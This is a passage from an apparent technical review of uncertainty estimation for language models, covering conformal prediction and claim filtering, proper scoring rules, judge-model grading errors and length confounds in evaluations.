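Expressions of doubt also appear to depend on the hidden state. When Braun and colleagues shifted the hidden state in the directions they associated with doubt, the models hesitated and lost confidence even on simple questions. This shows that the hidden state can change the wording, but not that a stated percentage normally reflects that state accurately. In Tan and colleagues' tests, classifiers that used the hidden state detected errors better than asking the model did, so the hidden state contains information missing from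 the model's own verdict.

Stated confidences can also contradict each other. If a model answers "Paris" with a confidence of 0.8 in one run and "Rome" with 0.7 in another, the two add up to 1.5, although only one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues checked these sums for the model trained with the Brier reward. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks they were often higher, but not as high as those of the model trained only for correctness.

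## Prediction sets and intervals with a coverage guarantee

A confidence score, even a recalibrated one, may be wrong by an unknown amount. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of labels or an interval of numbers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%, however good or bad the model is. This is simple for classifiers and regressors, but free text has too many possible answers to list, so researchers have changed what the set contains. An empty answer can satisfy one popular version of the guarantee for text.

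### A guarantee from ranks

Suppose developers have a trained house-price model and 19 sold houses that were not used to train it. They record how far each predicted price was from the sale price, sort the 19 errors by size and take the 18th smallest. If that error is 41,000 euros, a new house with a predicted price of 300,000 euros gets an interval from 259,000 to 341,000 euros. This interval has a 90% chance of containing the sale price.

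The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. The new house also has an error, still unknown, which makes 20 in total. If the 20 houses are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The probability that it is among the 18 smallest, and so that the price lies inside the interval, is 18/20. Using the 17th smallest error because 90% of 19 is about 17 would give a coverage of only 17/20, or 85%.

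With $n$ held-out cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, developers use the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(\text{covered}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The equality assumes that no two errors are tied. With fewer than nine held-out houses, $k$ is larger than $n$ for a 90% target, so only an infinitely wide interval guarantees that coverage. This procedure is called split conformal prediction because the held-out cases are separate from the training data. It does not assume a bell curve or an accurate model, but a poor model has large errors and therefore wide intervals.

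For a classifier, developers can score how badly a label fits an input as one minus the label's probability. They compute this score for the true labels of 19 held-out photographs and again take the 18th smallest. If it is 0.80, the set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. The earlier photograph, with 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.09 for "fox", gets the set {cat, dog}. A clearer picture with 0.95 for "cat" gets {cat} alone, so the size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. With this score, the set can also be empty, for example when ten labels each have a probability of 0.10.

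### What the guarantee averages over

Exchangeability holds when the held-out and new cases are independent draws from the same source. It fails if prices rise after the held-out houses are sold, because the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% coverage is an average over cases. As with recalibrated confidence, coverage can be higher for city flats and lower for farmhouses, so the buyer of a particular farmhouse would be wrong to treat the interval as 90% certain.

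The 90% is also an average over the possible choices of held-out cases. With only 19 held-out houses, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting intervals cover fewer than 80% of later houses. With 999, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

The basic intervals have another weakness, which is that they are equally wide for every house. Romano and colleagues (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from a model that predicts a lower quantile $q_{\text{lo}}(x)$ and an upper quantile $q_{\text{hi}}(x)$, so its intervals are already wider for houses that are hard to price. For each held-out house they compute

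$$E_i = \max\bigl(q_{\text{lo}}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - q_{\text{hi}}(x_i)\bigr)$$

This is the distance by which the price $y_i$ falls outside the predicted interval, and it is negative if the price is inside. For a predicted interval from 260,000 to 350,000 euros, a sale at 365,000 gives a score of 15,000 and a sale at 340,000 gives −10,000. The method then adds the $k$-th smallest score to the upper end of every new interval and subtracts it from the lower end. If that score is 12,000 euros, each interval grows by 12,000 at both ends. If it is negative, the original intervals were too wide and they shrink. The widths now vary with the house, but the guarantee still holds only on average over houses.

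### Sampling until the set is good enough

Building the label set above requires a score for every possible label, which is impossible when the outputs are texts. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build the set by sampling instead. Their program repeatedly draws an answer from the language model and adds it to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an answer already in the set. The program stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or when it has drawn 20 answers.

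Developers must choose three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping. They try many combinations on held-out prompts, using a correctness function to determine which answers are acceptable. A prompt counts as a failure if its set contains no acceptable answer.

A bad combination can pass by luck, so Quach and colleagues test each one statistically. Suppose the target is 90% and there are 100 held-out prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of four or fewer failures would be 2.4%, and of five or fewer, 5.8%. With a permitted risk of 5%, a combination therefore passes if it has at most four failures. Testing many combinations would make it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the program first orders them from most to least promising on separate data and stops at the first one that fails the test. From those that passed, it picks one that gives small sets with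 few wasted samples.

The resulting guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of held-out prompts, at least 90% of new prompts will get a set containing an acceptable answer. Unlike plain split conformal prediction, this guarantee limits the risk from an unlucky choice of held-out prompts.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA. Averaged over 100 trials, the failure rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the answers' probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those produced by taking a fixed number of samples.

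"Acceptable" meant something different in each task. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly, and a summary had to share enough words with one written by a person. An X-ray report passed if a separate program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. If a correctness function rejects some good answers but never accepts a bad one, the guarantee still holds, but the sets are larger than necessary.

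### When the right answer is never sampled

A classifier can always reach its coverage target by including every label, but a language model's set can only contain answers it has sampled. If a right answer appears among the 20 permitted samples for only 70% of questions, coverage cannot exceed 70% whatever the thresholds, so a 90% target is impossible. Calibration will then normally find no valid combination of thresholds, and the method will return no setting.

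Whether more samples would help depends on how probable the right answer is. If each independent sample is right with probability $p$, the number of samples needed to fail at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time is

$$\left\lceil \frac{\log \epsilon}{\log (1-p)} \right\rceil$$

A 90% target requires 7 samples when $p$ is 0.3 and 230 when $p$ is 0.01. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, no number of samples is enough.

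*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) proposes sampling answers to a question for as long as another sample would substantially reduce the missing probability, which is the share of the model's probability that belongs to answers that have not yet appeared. It estimates this share using a method related to the species-counting estimates that McCabe and colleagues applied to meanings. This makes better use of a limited number of samples, but it cannot find an answer that the model never gives.

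### Deleting doubtful claims

A set of answers also leaves the user to find the right one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single answer and make it less specific until it is probably right. In their example, Abraham Lincoln was born on Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The answer "Kentucky" is right for any birthplace in the state, so it represents a set of more specific answers. Removing detail enlarges this set, just as widening an interval includes more values.

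A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a program gives each claim a score. One way to score a claim is to sample five more answers and count how many contain it. For each held-out answer, people mark every claim as right or wrong, and the developers find the lowest score threshold that would remove every wrong claim.

Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 3 is wrong. The threshold has to be above 3 to delete the wrong claim, so it also deletes the correct claim with a score of 1. The developers find such a threshold for each of 19 held-out answers and, for an 80% target, use the 16th smallest. In a new answer, they delete every claim that scores below this threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a text. By the same argument about ranks, all the remaining claims are right in at least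 80% of new answers, provided that joining them adds no errors.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, marking its answers to 50 prompts per task by hand. These are approximate results with the score based on repeated sampling:

| Task | Answers with no wrong claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | half |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
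| Competition maths (MATH) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, for example, included his party, his political campaigns and his work as a historian. The filtered version kept only the claims that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

Across 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves, the average share of error-free answers closely matched the target. The share had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits, so a single deployment calibrated on 25 prompts could fall well above or below its target.

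### Why an empty answer passes

The guarantee requires that no wrong claim remains, so a program that deleted every claim would always satisfy it. The method depends on allowing empty answers, because the proof requires a safe threshold for every held-out answer, and if every claim in an answer is wrong, the only safe threshold removes them all.

The amount of text that remains therefore depends on the claim scores. If four of the 19 held-out answers contain a wrong claim with the top score of 5, the 16th smallest threshold is above 5. Every new answer is then empty, which still meets the 80% target.

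Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, respond by fixing how much text to keep and letting the probability of correctness vary. They use one part of the labelled data to learn what probability each kind of prompt can support if the filter keeps at least 70% of the claims, and the other part to calibrate the filter at those probabilities. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while their method kept almost all of it and attached a probability of 63%.

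In tests on medical questions, the attached probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

Cherian and colleagues also improved the claim scores by combining four existing ones, with weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible after filtering. At a fixed 90% level, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

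They also address the problem that coverage is only right on average. They use the pinball loss to predict a threshold from features of the prompt and answer, instead of using one threshold for all prompts. If the features sort prompts into separate groups, this amounts to roughly one threshold per group. They tested the method on more than 8,000 biographies, grouped by how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page. A single threshold left too many errors in biographies of obscure people. The new method met its target in every group by deleting more claims from those biographies and fewer from the others. However, the claim scores were so weak on this task that the guarantee allowed up to three false claims per biography.

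These changes let the user see the loss of text and make a choice about it, but they do not make the underlying answer more reliable. An empty answer still counts as error-free in the theory, and a probability of 63% means that more than a third of such answers may contain an unsupported claim.

### Filtering compared with abstaining

Deleting claims works poorly in mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones. Removing a doubtful step from the middle of a solution can leave a conclusion that no longer follows. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct.

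*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) selects among whole answers instead of removing parts of them. A language model estimates the probability that each claim in an answer is right, assuming that the earlier claims are, and the program multiplies these estimates to score the answer. For example, four claims with estimates of 0.9 each give a score of 0.66. The program drops answers that score below a calibrated threshold, then picks at random from the rest or abstains.

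Abstention starts with a weight of 0.1, and 20 sampled answers share the other 0.9, so each gets 0.045. If four answers pass the threshold, the remaining weight is 0.1 + 4 × 0.045 = 0.28, and the program abstains with probability 0.1/0.28, or 0.36. If one of the four is wrong, the program gives a wrong answer with probability 0.045/0.28, or 0.16. The calibration averages this probability of a wrong answer over the held-out prompts and raises the threshold until the average is low enough, with a small margin for the new prompt.

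They compared this method with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on answers from Llama 3.3 70B to 682 biography prompts and 500 maths problems. Both methods met their targets on biographies. On maths, the filter left a large share of solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. As the target rose, a larger share of the solutions the new method gave were complete, because it abstained on the hard problems.

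Abstaining was less attractive for biographies, which, unlike proofs, are still useful with half their content missing. GPT-5.4, which judged the results, rated heavily edited biographies higher than refusals, so the filter had the better average rating when abstentions were included.

Both methods count an abstention or an empty answer as correct, which can make their targets misleading. For example, a system that abstains on half of all prompts and answers 60% of the rest correctly meets an 80% target, but a user who looks only at the answers will see 60% accuracy.

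### Tests with mismatched data

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested claim filtering on models that received a reference text with each question. At high factuality targets, many filtered answers were empty or no longer contained enough to answer the question, even though the reference text did. They propose two measures that account for empty answers. The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and the second measure counts how many of those answers are free of errors.

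Chen and colleagues also tested filters on new data that did not match the calibration data. In one experiment, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters wrote the new answers, and they compared filters calibrated on Qwen3's own answers with filters calibrated on 50 human-labelled examples from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly on maths. Some filters that scored claims with an entailment model stayed above the target, but only by deleting many more true claims. Their advantage was not consistent when the researchers repeated the test with other language models.

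In another experiment, they replaced some of the true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the proportion of false claims rose from 10% to 50%. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but when a quarter of the claims in both sets were false, far more answers ended up empty. Developers would also need to know roughly how many false claims to expect.

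These experiments change the source and content of the claims but not the wording of the prompts. Chen and colleagues note that a change in how users phrase their questions can also break exchangeability, but they did not measure its effect. The coverage guarantee does not apply in that case. For example, if a threshold lets a wrong claim through in 10% of calibration answers but in 30% of answers to newly phrased questions, the share of error-free answers falls from 90% to 70%.

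Cherian and colleagues can extend their guarantee to types of prompt shift that developers specify in advance, but not to arbitrary shifts. Quach and colleagues also exclude multi-turn conversations, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. Changes after a system is deployed are a separate problem.

### What a judge model's labels guarantee

Conformal methods guarantee agreement with the labels used for calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that their theorem holds for any checker, including an automatic one, that labels each claim as supported or unsupported. If a language model supplied the labels, a 90% guarantee means that this model would label every remaining claim as supported in at least 90% of new answers.

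Most of these experiments have that kind of guarantee. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check medical claims against reference answers, many of which a language model had written. Emmenegger and colleagues used GPT-5.4, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano after comparing its labels with human ones. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their data themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers.

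We can bound the true rate if we know how often the judge approves answers that contain an error. Suppose the judge approves 90% of filtered answers, and 5% of all filtered answers are approved despite containing an error. Then at least 85% of filtered answers are free of errors.

Different kinds of labelling mistakes have opposite effects. *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies a conformal filter to descriptions of images, tested random mistakes by flipping some of the calibration labels from right to wrong or the reverse. The target was an error rate of at most 10%, measured against the unflipped labels:

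| Labels flipped | Error rate | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | below 0.1% | 77.1% |

Random flips made the filter safer but much less useful. This is probably because most high-scoring claims are true, so the flips mainly make them look like errors, and the threshold rises to remove them.

A judge's mistakes are often systematic. If it shares a popular misconception with the model that wrote the answers, the false claim can have a high score and be labelled "right", so calibration does not treat it as an error to delete. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that such bias could make the threshold too lenient, but does not test this. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) suggests using a small set of answers with trusted labels to estimate how often a judge wrongly approves and wrongly rejects answers, then allowing for those rates in the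 statistical test. This again requires people to check some of the answers.

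## How uncertainty scores are tested

A judge's mistakes weaken coverage guarantees and also affect every AUROC and ECE for free text. They can make a good uncertainty score look poor or a useless one look good. Tests of classifiers and regressors mostly avoid this problem.

### Proper scores for labels and numbers

AUROC measures only ranking, and ECE measures only calibration. Proper scoring rules, such as log loss and the Brier score, depend on both, and lower scores are better. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

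Honest forecasts minimise both scores on average. Damani and colleagues' reward relies on this property of the Brier score. For log loss, suppose an event has a true probability of $p$ and the forecast is $q$. The average is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Its slope with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the lowest point is at $q=p$.

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong prediction made with 0.99 confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 0.9999 confidence, the Brier score rises only to about 1, but the log loss doubles to 9.2. If even one outcome occurs that was given a probability of zero, the average log loss is infinite.

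For regressors, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numbers. A house-price forecast gives, for every price $z$, a probability $F(z)$ that the house sells for $z$ or less. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these yes-or-no forecasts:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

The term in bold is 1 if the actual price $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Honest probabilities minimise each of the Brier scores on average, so they also minimise the total. The CRPS is in euros. If a house with a predicted mean of 300,000 euros sells for 340,000, the CRPS is about 29,000 for a standard deviation of 20,000 and about 24,000 for a standard deviation of 40,000. A forecast of 300,000 with no spread scores 40,000, the absolute error.

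A proper score doesn't show why a forecast is bad. The ten invented predictions from earlier, with perfect ranking and an ECE of 0.35, have a Brier score of 0.34. Giving all ten a confidence of 0.6 improves the Brier score to 0.24 but makes the ranking useless. Evaluators therefore need separate measures of calibration and ranking to decide whether to recalibrate an uncertainty score or replace it.

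For text, evaluators can use the Brier score by treating "this answer is right" as the event. They first have to convert a score such as semantic entropy to a probability. Log loss on the reference answer's exact wording would not work, because it would penalise a model for giving "It's Paris" a higher probability than "Paris".

### From an answer to a verdict

Evaluators usually judge whether a generated answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues list how 14 earlier studies, 11 of which tested question answering, judged correctness. Five of the 14 used ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures, and five used a judge model. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE in their paper on semantic entropy, while Farquhar and colleagues used a judge model in theirs, so the AUROC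 values in the two papers are not directly comparable.

Word overlap penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer contains all of the reference, but only one sixth of the answer's words match. Combining these two shares in the usual way gives a score of 0.29, so the answer counts as right at a threshold of 0.2 but wrong at 0.5. Vashurin and colleagues point out that adding "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while hardly changing its overlap. Against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is not Paris" scores 0.92.

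Software can also introduce errors. BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation, counts matching sequences of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation returns zero if either text has fewer than four words, and that the implementation of ROUGE-2 returns zero if either has fewer than two. Most reference answers in the question sets they studied are one or two words long, so this BLEU implementation would give the answer "Paris" a score of zero even when the reference is also "Paris".

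Embedding measures such as BERTScore compare lists of numbers that a language model computes for the words in context. They handle synonyms better, but they also need a threshold. AlignScore uses a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. A judge model receives the question, the reference and the answer, and replies yes or no. The reply can depend on which model is used, the prompt and random sampling.

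These functions disagree enough to change which uncertainty method wins. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores and recorded how often each was among the best three on question-answering tests. They graded the answers with a range of judges and averaged the results, then repeated the count with whichever correctness function most favoured each score:

| Score | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable function |
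|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| G-NLL (greedy answer) | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, averaged per token | 56% | 67% |

If the order were random, each score would be in the top three 21% of the time. A researcher who tried several correctness functions and reported the best result could therefore make even answer length look like one of the leading methods. A researcher who picks one function without checking others could get the same advantage by luck, and the table doesn't show that anyone sought it deliberately.

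### What random grading errors do

Suppose a judge reverses each verdict with probability $p$, regardless of the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the effect on the AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=(1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC}+p$$

When one answer is marked right and another wrong, both verdicts are true with probability $(1-p)^2$, and the score then ranks the pair correctly with probability equal to the true AUROC. Both verdicts are false with probability $p^2$, which reverses the correct order. In the remaining cases the answers are both right or both wrong, so each is equally likely to be ranked first. Adding the three cases gives the formula. With 10% random errors, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1, or 0.74.

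The appendix to their paper states that the derivation assumes balanced classes, meaning equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without this assumption, the loss depends on $a$, the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$, the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=0.5+(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5)(a+b-1)$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right. The judge wrongly rejects 90 of them and correctly rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, so half of the answers it marks wrong are in fact right. These are the results for a true AUROC of 0.80 and 10% random errors:

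| Share of answers that are right | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.65 |
| 94% | 0.61 |

The last row is realistic, since two of the models that Ielanskyi and colleagues tested were right on 94% of the answerable questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The same judge therefore makes uncertainty scores look worse as models improve.

Random errors in labelling answers right or wrong move every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data they don't change the order of the methods. But they make differences between methods harder to detect. When 90% of answers are right and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a true gap of 0.05 between two methods shrinks to 0.024.

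Judge errors also distort calibration. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right, and the judge errs on 10% of both right and wrong answers. The judge then marks the answer right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The expected Brier score is lowest at a confidence of 0.82, so a model that predicts the judge's verdict scores better than one that correctly reports 0.9.

### Averaging over judges

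Ielanskyi and colleagues propose grading the same answers with several judges, computing a separate AUROC from each judge's verdicts and averaging the results. Their judges were 16 combinations of model, prompt and temperature. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance was as high as 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The grading for all their experiments cost about 40 dollars, because each verdict is only a few tokens long.

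The average AUROC across judges varies less than a single judge's, but it is still too low. If ten judges each make 10% random errors on a balanced test, each gives an AUROC of 0.74, so the average is also 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each answer before computing the AUROC would remove more of the error. With three judges who make independent 10% errors, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the measured AUROC would be 0.78.

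Neither remedy removes errors that the judges share. Eleven of the 16 combinations used models from the Llama 3 family, which may make similar mistakes. A faulty reference answer can also mislead every judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at" instead of "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", without specifying the year. Looking at where judges disagree is also an easy way to find faulty questions, although it misses those on which all the judges make the same mistake.

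### Length can count twice

Systematic grading errors can raise an AUROC as well as lower it. Answer length is the best-known cause. Many uncertainty scores, such as the negative log of the sequence probability, increase with answer length. If the correctness function also marks long answers wrong too often, the score appears to predict errors only because the score and the grades both depend on length.

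Suppose a model writes 500 short and 500 long answers, and 80% of each are right. Length then doesn't predict which answers are wrong, so its AUROC is 0.50. Suppose a grader then marks a quarter of the right long answers as wrong because of their extra words. The grader makes 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts, the same 10% as the random judge, but the AUROC of length rises to 0.62.

According to Braun and colleagues, Santilli and colleagues found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that length biases shared by uncertainty scores and correctness functions can distort evaluations. Ielanskyi and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of the study, Santilli's group compared ROUGE-L and judge models with human annotators and recommended the judge models.

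Better grading doesn't remove the whole effect of length, because wrong answers often really are longer. In their October 2026 work on U-Space, Braun and colleagues tested three reasoning models with 24 to 31 billion parameters on four benchmarks of trivia, maths and specialist knowledge. The median wrong response was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.686, slightly better than semantic entropy with ten samples.

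To find out what each score adds, they sorted the responses from each model and benchmark into ten groups by number of tokens. They computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results, so that the test only compared responses of similar length:

| Score | AUROC, all responses | Change with length control |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | −0.162 |
| Disagreement after small random changes to the weights | 0.696 | −0.094 |
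| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | −0.018 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | −0.015 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.567 | −0.011 |
| Braun and colleagues' own score | 0.711 | −0.018 |

With length control, the AUROC of length fell to 0.524, close to chance. It probably stayed above 0.5 because lengths still vary a little within each group. Changing the weights requires five extra passes through the model, but with length control this method did worse than mean token entropy, which requires none. Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers and was only 0.001 better than mean token entropy.

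The length-controlled AUROC is narrower than the ordinary one, because it measures whether a score that takes more compute adds anything to a count of tokens. If a model writes more when a question is hard, length is useful information, and a company that wants to flag errors has no reason to ignore it. The controlled figure is also noisier, because each group contained about 100 responses. Gemma 4 was right on 89% of one benchmark's questions, so its groups there had only about 11 errors on average.

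Braun and colleagues also changed the length directly. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and forced it to count "1, 2, 3" and so on, for up to 20,000 tokens, before giving the same answer. They checked that the answer remained the model's most probable continuation, so its correctness could not change. Scores that add up token uncertainties rose with every number counted. Dividing by length didn't make the scores independent of length, because the average moved towards the low uncertainty of the counting.

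### What a large comparison found

Vashurin and colleagues used their LM-Polygraph software to build a common test for more than two dozen methods. It covers question answering, translation and summaries, as well as fact-checking of biographies in four languages. They mostly use the PRR because an AUROC requires a cut-off between right and wrong, which they say researchers have often chosen arbitrarily. They also criticize many studies for omitting sequence probability, a simple baseline that is hard to beat on short answers.

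Their results depend strongly on the length of the output. These are PRR values for two base models, Mistral with 7 billion parameters and Stable LM 2 with 12 billion, across all the question-answering, translation and summary tasks:

| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
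| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average entailment between samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

Comparing sampled answers helped most when the output was long, but length may not be the cause, because the columns also differ in the kind of task. Multiple-choice answers are one or two characters long, while most of the longest outputs are solutions, translations or summaries. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that these models were too small to assess their own answers, which would explain the negative values in the last row.

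The best method also depended on the task and the model. In tests that used only the text output of post-trained models, comparing samples worked best on TriviaQA and on questions about conversations. Verbalised confidence worked best on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where samples vary little because there are only four options.

For translation, the best method depended on the quality measure. No method was clearly best with COMET, a program trained to rate translations, but methods based on entailment between samples were clearly best with AlignScore. Entailment and AlignScore both measure whether one text supports another, so their scores may agree for reasons that have little to do with translation quality. For summaries, one method did far better than all the others when quality was measured with ROUGE-L, but Vashurin and colleagues suspect that this reflects a weakness of ROUGE-L.

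AlignScore is the main quality measure in the table above, and Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked methods differently from both judges and word overlap. They used its default settings with a small model and think adjustments might improve the agreement. Still, a result that appears only with AlignScore needs to be confirmed with another measure.

### Tests that need no judge

Some tasks allow exact grading. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where unit tests run each generated program and check its output, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text meets stated constraints. Unit tests can miss faults in cases they don't cover, but their results are the same every time and don't depend on wording.

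These tasks also let researchers check the judges. A COLLIE reference is only one of many valid texts, so a judge that requires an answer to match the reference's meaning can reject a valid answer. Most approximate correctness functions ranked the uncertainty methods differently from exact grading. Only the largest judges came close to the exact-grading ranking, and only when the prompt described the references as examples. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than changing the judge's temperature.

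No single uncertainty method was best across the exact tests. Greedy-answer probability and EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers are spread, both did well on code. Ielanskyi and colleagues combined results from many tasks using Elo ratings, as in chess. Each test counts as a game between two methods, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. A method rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it on a given test. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, so a high rating may reflect many tiny advantages.

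Evaluators can also test uncertainty scores without grading answers. They can mix in questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, or shuffle more and more of the text's words, and check whether the score rises. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' shuffling test, answer length did very well as an uncertainty score, and averaging over tokens helped, although it hurt in most of their other tests. These tests show whether a score responds to damaged input, but they can't replace a test of whether it predicts errors, because a model may still answer correctly from a slightly shuffled text.

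### What a sound test needs

A good test includes tasks that a program can grade exactly. It also includes free-text questions, because a method that works on code may fail on trivia. For the free text, people should check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. If they check 200 and find 10% wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. The same error rate can lower a good AUROC or raise a useless one, depending on which verdicts are wrong, so the checkers should also compare error rates between long and short answers and between rejected and accepted ones.

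Vashurin and colleagues checked GPT-4's grading of claims in biographies against human judgments. GPT-4 agreed with people on 98% of 97 English claims and 89% of 132 Arabic claims, 28% of which were false. If its errors in Arabic were random, an uncertainty method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to score about 0.71. Part of any difference between the method's English and Arabic scores would then come from GPT-4's grading errors.

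The results should include answer length and sequence probability as baselines, with and without controlling for length. Questions with several right answers and vague questions need separate results, because Goloburda and colleagues found that performance on them drops by different amounts for different methods. A test without these questions would favour methods that treat harmless variation in answers as error.

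Calibration must be measured separately, on data not used to fit the confidence scores. Vashurin and colleagues use a form of isotonic regression to map raw scores to the average quality of held-out outputs, and treat the result as the confidence. They then measure the average squared difference between this confidence and the quality of new outputs, which extends the Brier score to graded quality.

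## Long answers and multi-step agent runs

Most of the experiments so far used short answers that were either right or wrong. A page of text can be partly right, so a single confidence figure for it could mean several things, such as the share of claims expected to be right or the chance that all of them are. In the earlier example of twenty independent facts, each with a 95% chance of being right, nineteen are right on average, but the chance that all twenty are right is 36%. Neither figure shows the reader which facts to check. Agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps, have a similar problem, because one bad action among fifty can ruin the run.

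### Splitting an answer into claims

According to Liang and colleagues, a score for a whole text is often too coarse for judging correctness, and a single token is too small to carry a meaning. Researchers therefore score individual claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages these methods share. A program splits the answer into sentences or claims, scores each one, and combines the scores if the user wants one score for the whole text.

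A language model usually splits the answer into claims. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, one each about her place of birth, year of birth and prizes. Each claim has to name Marie Curie, because nobody can check "she won two Nobel Prizes" without knowing who "she" is.

Splitting can also count one mistake several times. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2026) gives an example in which one sentence yields separate claims that a person is a scientist, one of the most influential scientists, and one of the most influential scientists of the 20th century. If the person was not a scientist, all three claims are false. The splitting model may also correct a false statement while rewriting it, which hides the error from the scoring step. Zhang and colleagues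 included an example in their prompt to discourage such corrections.

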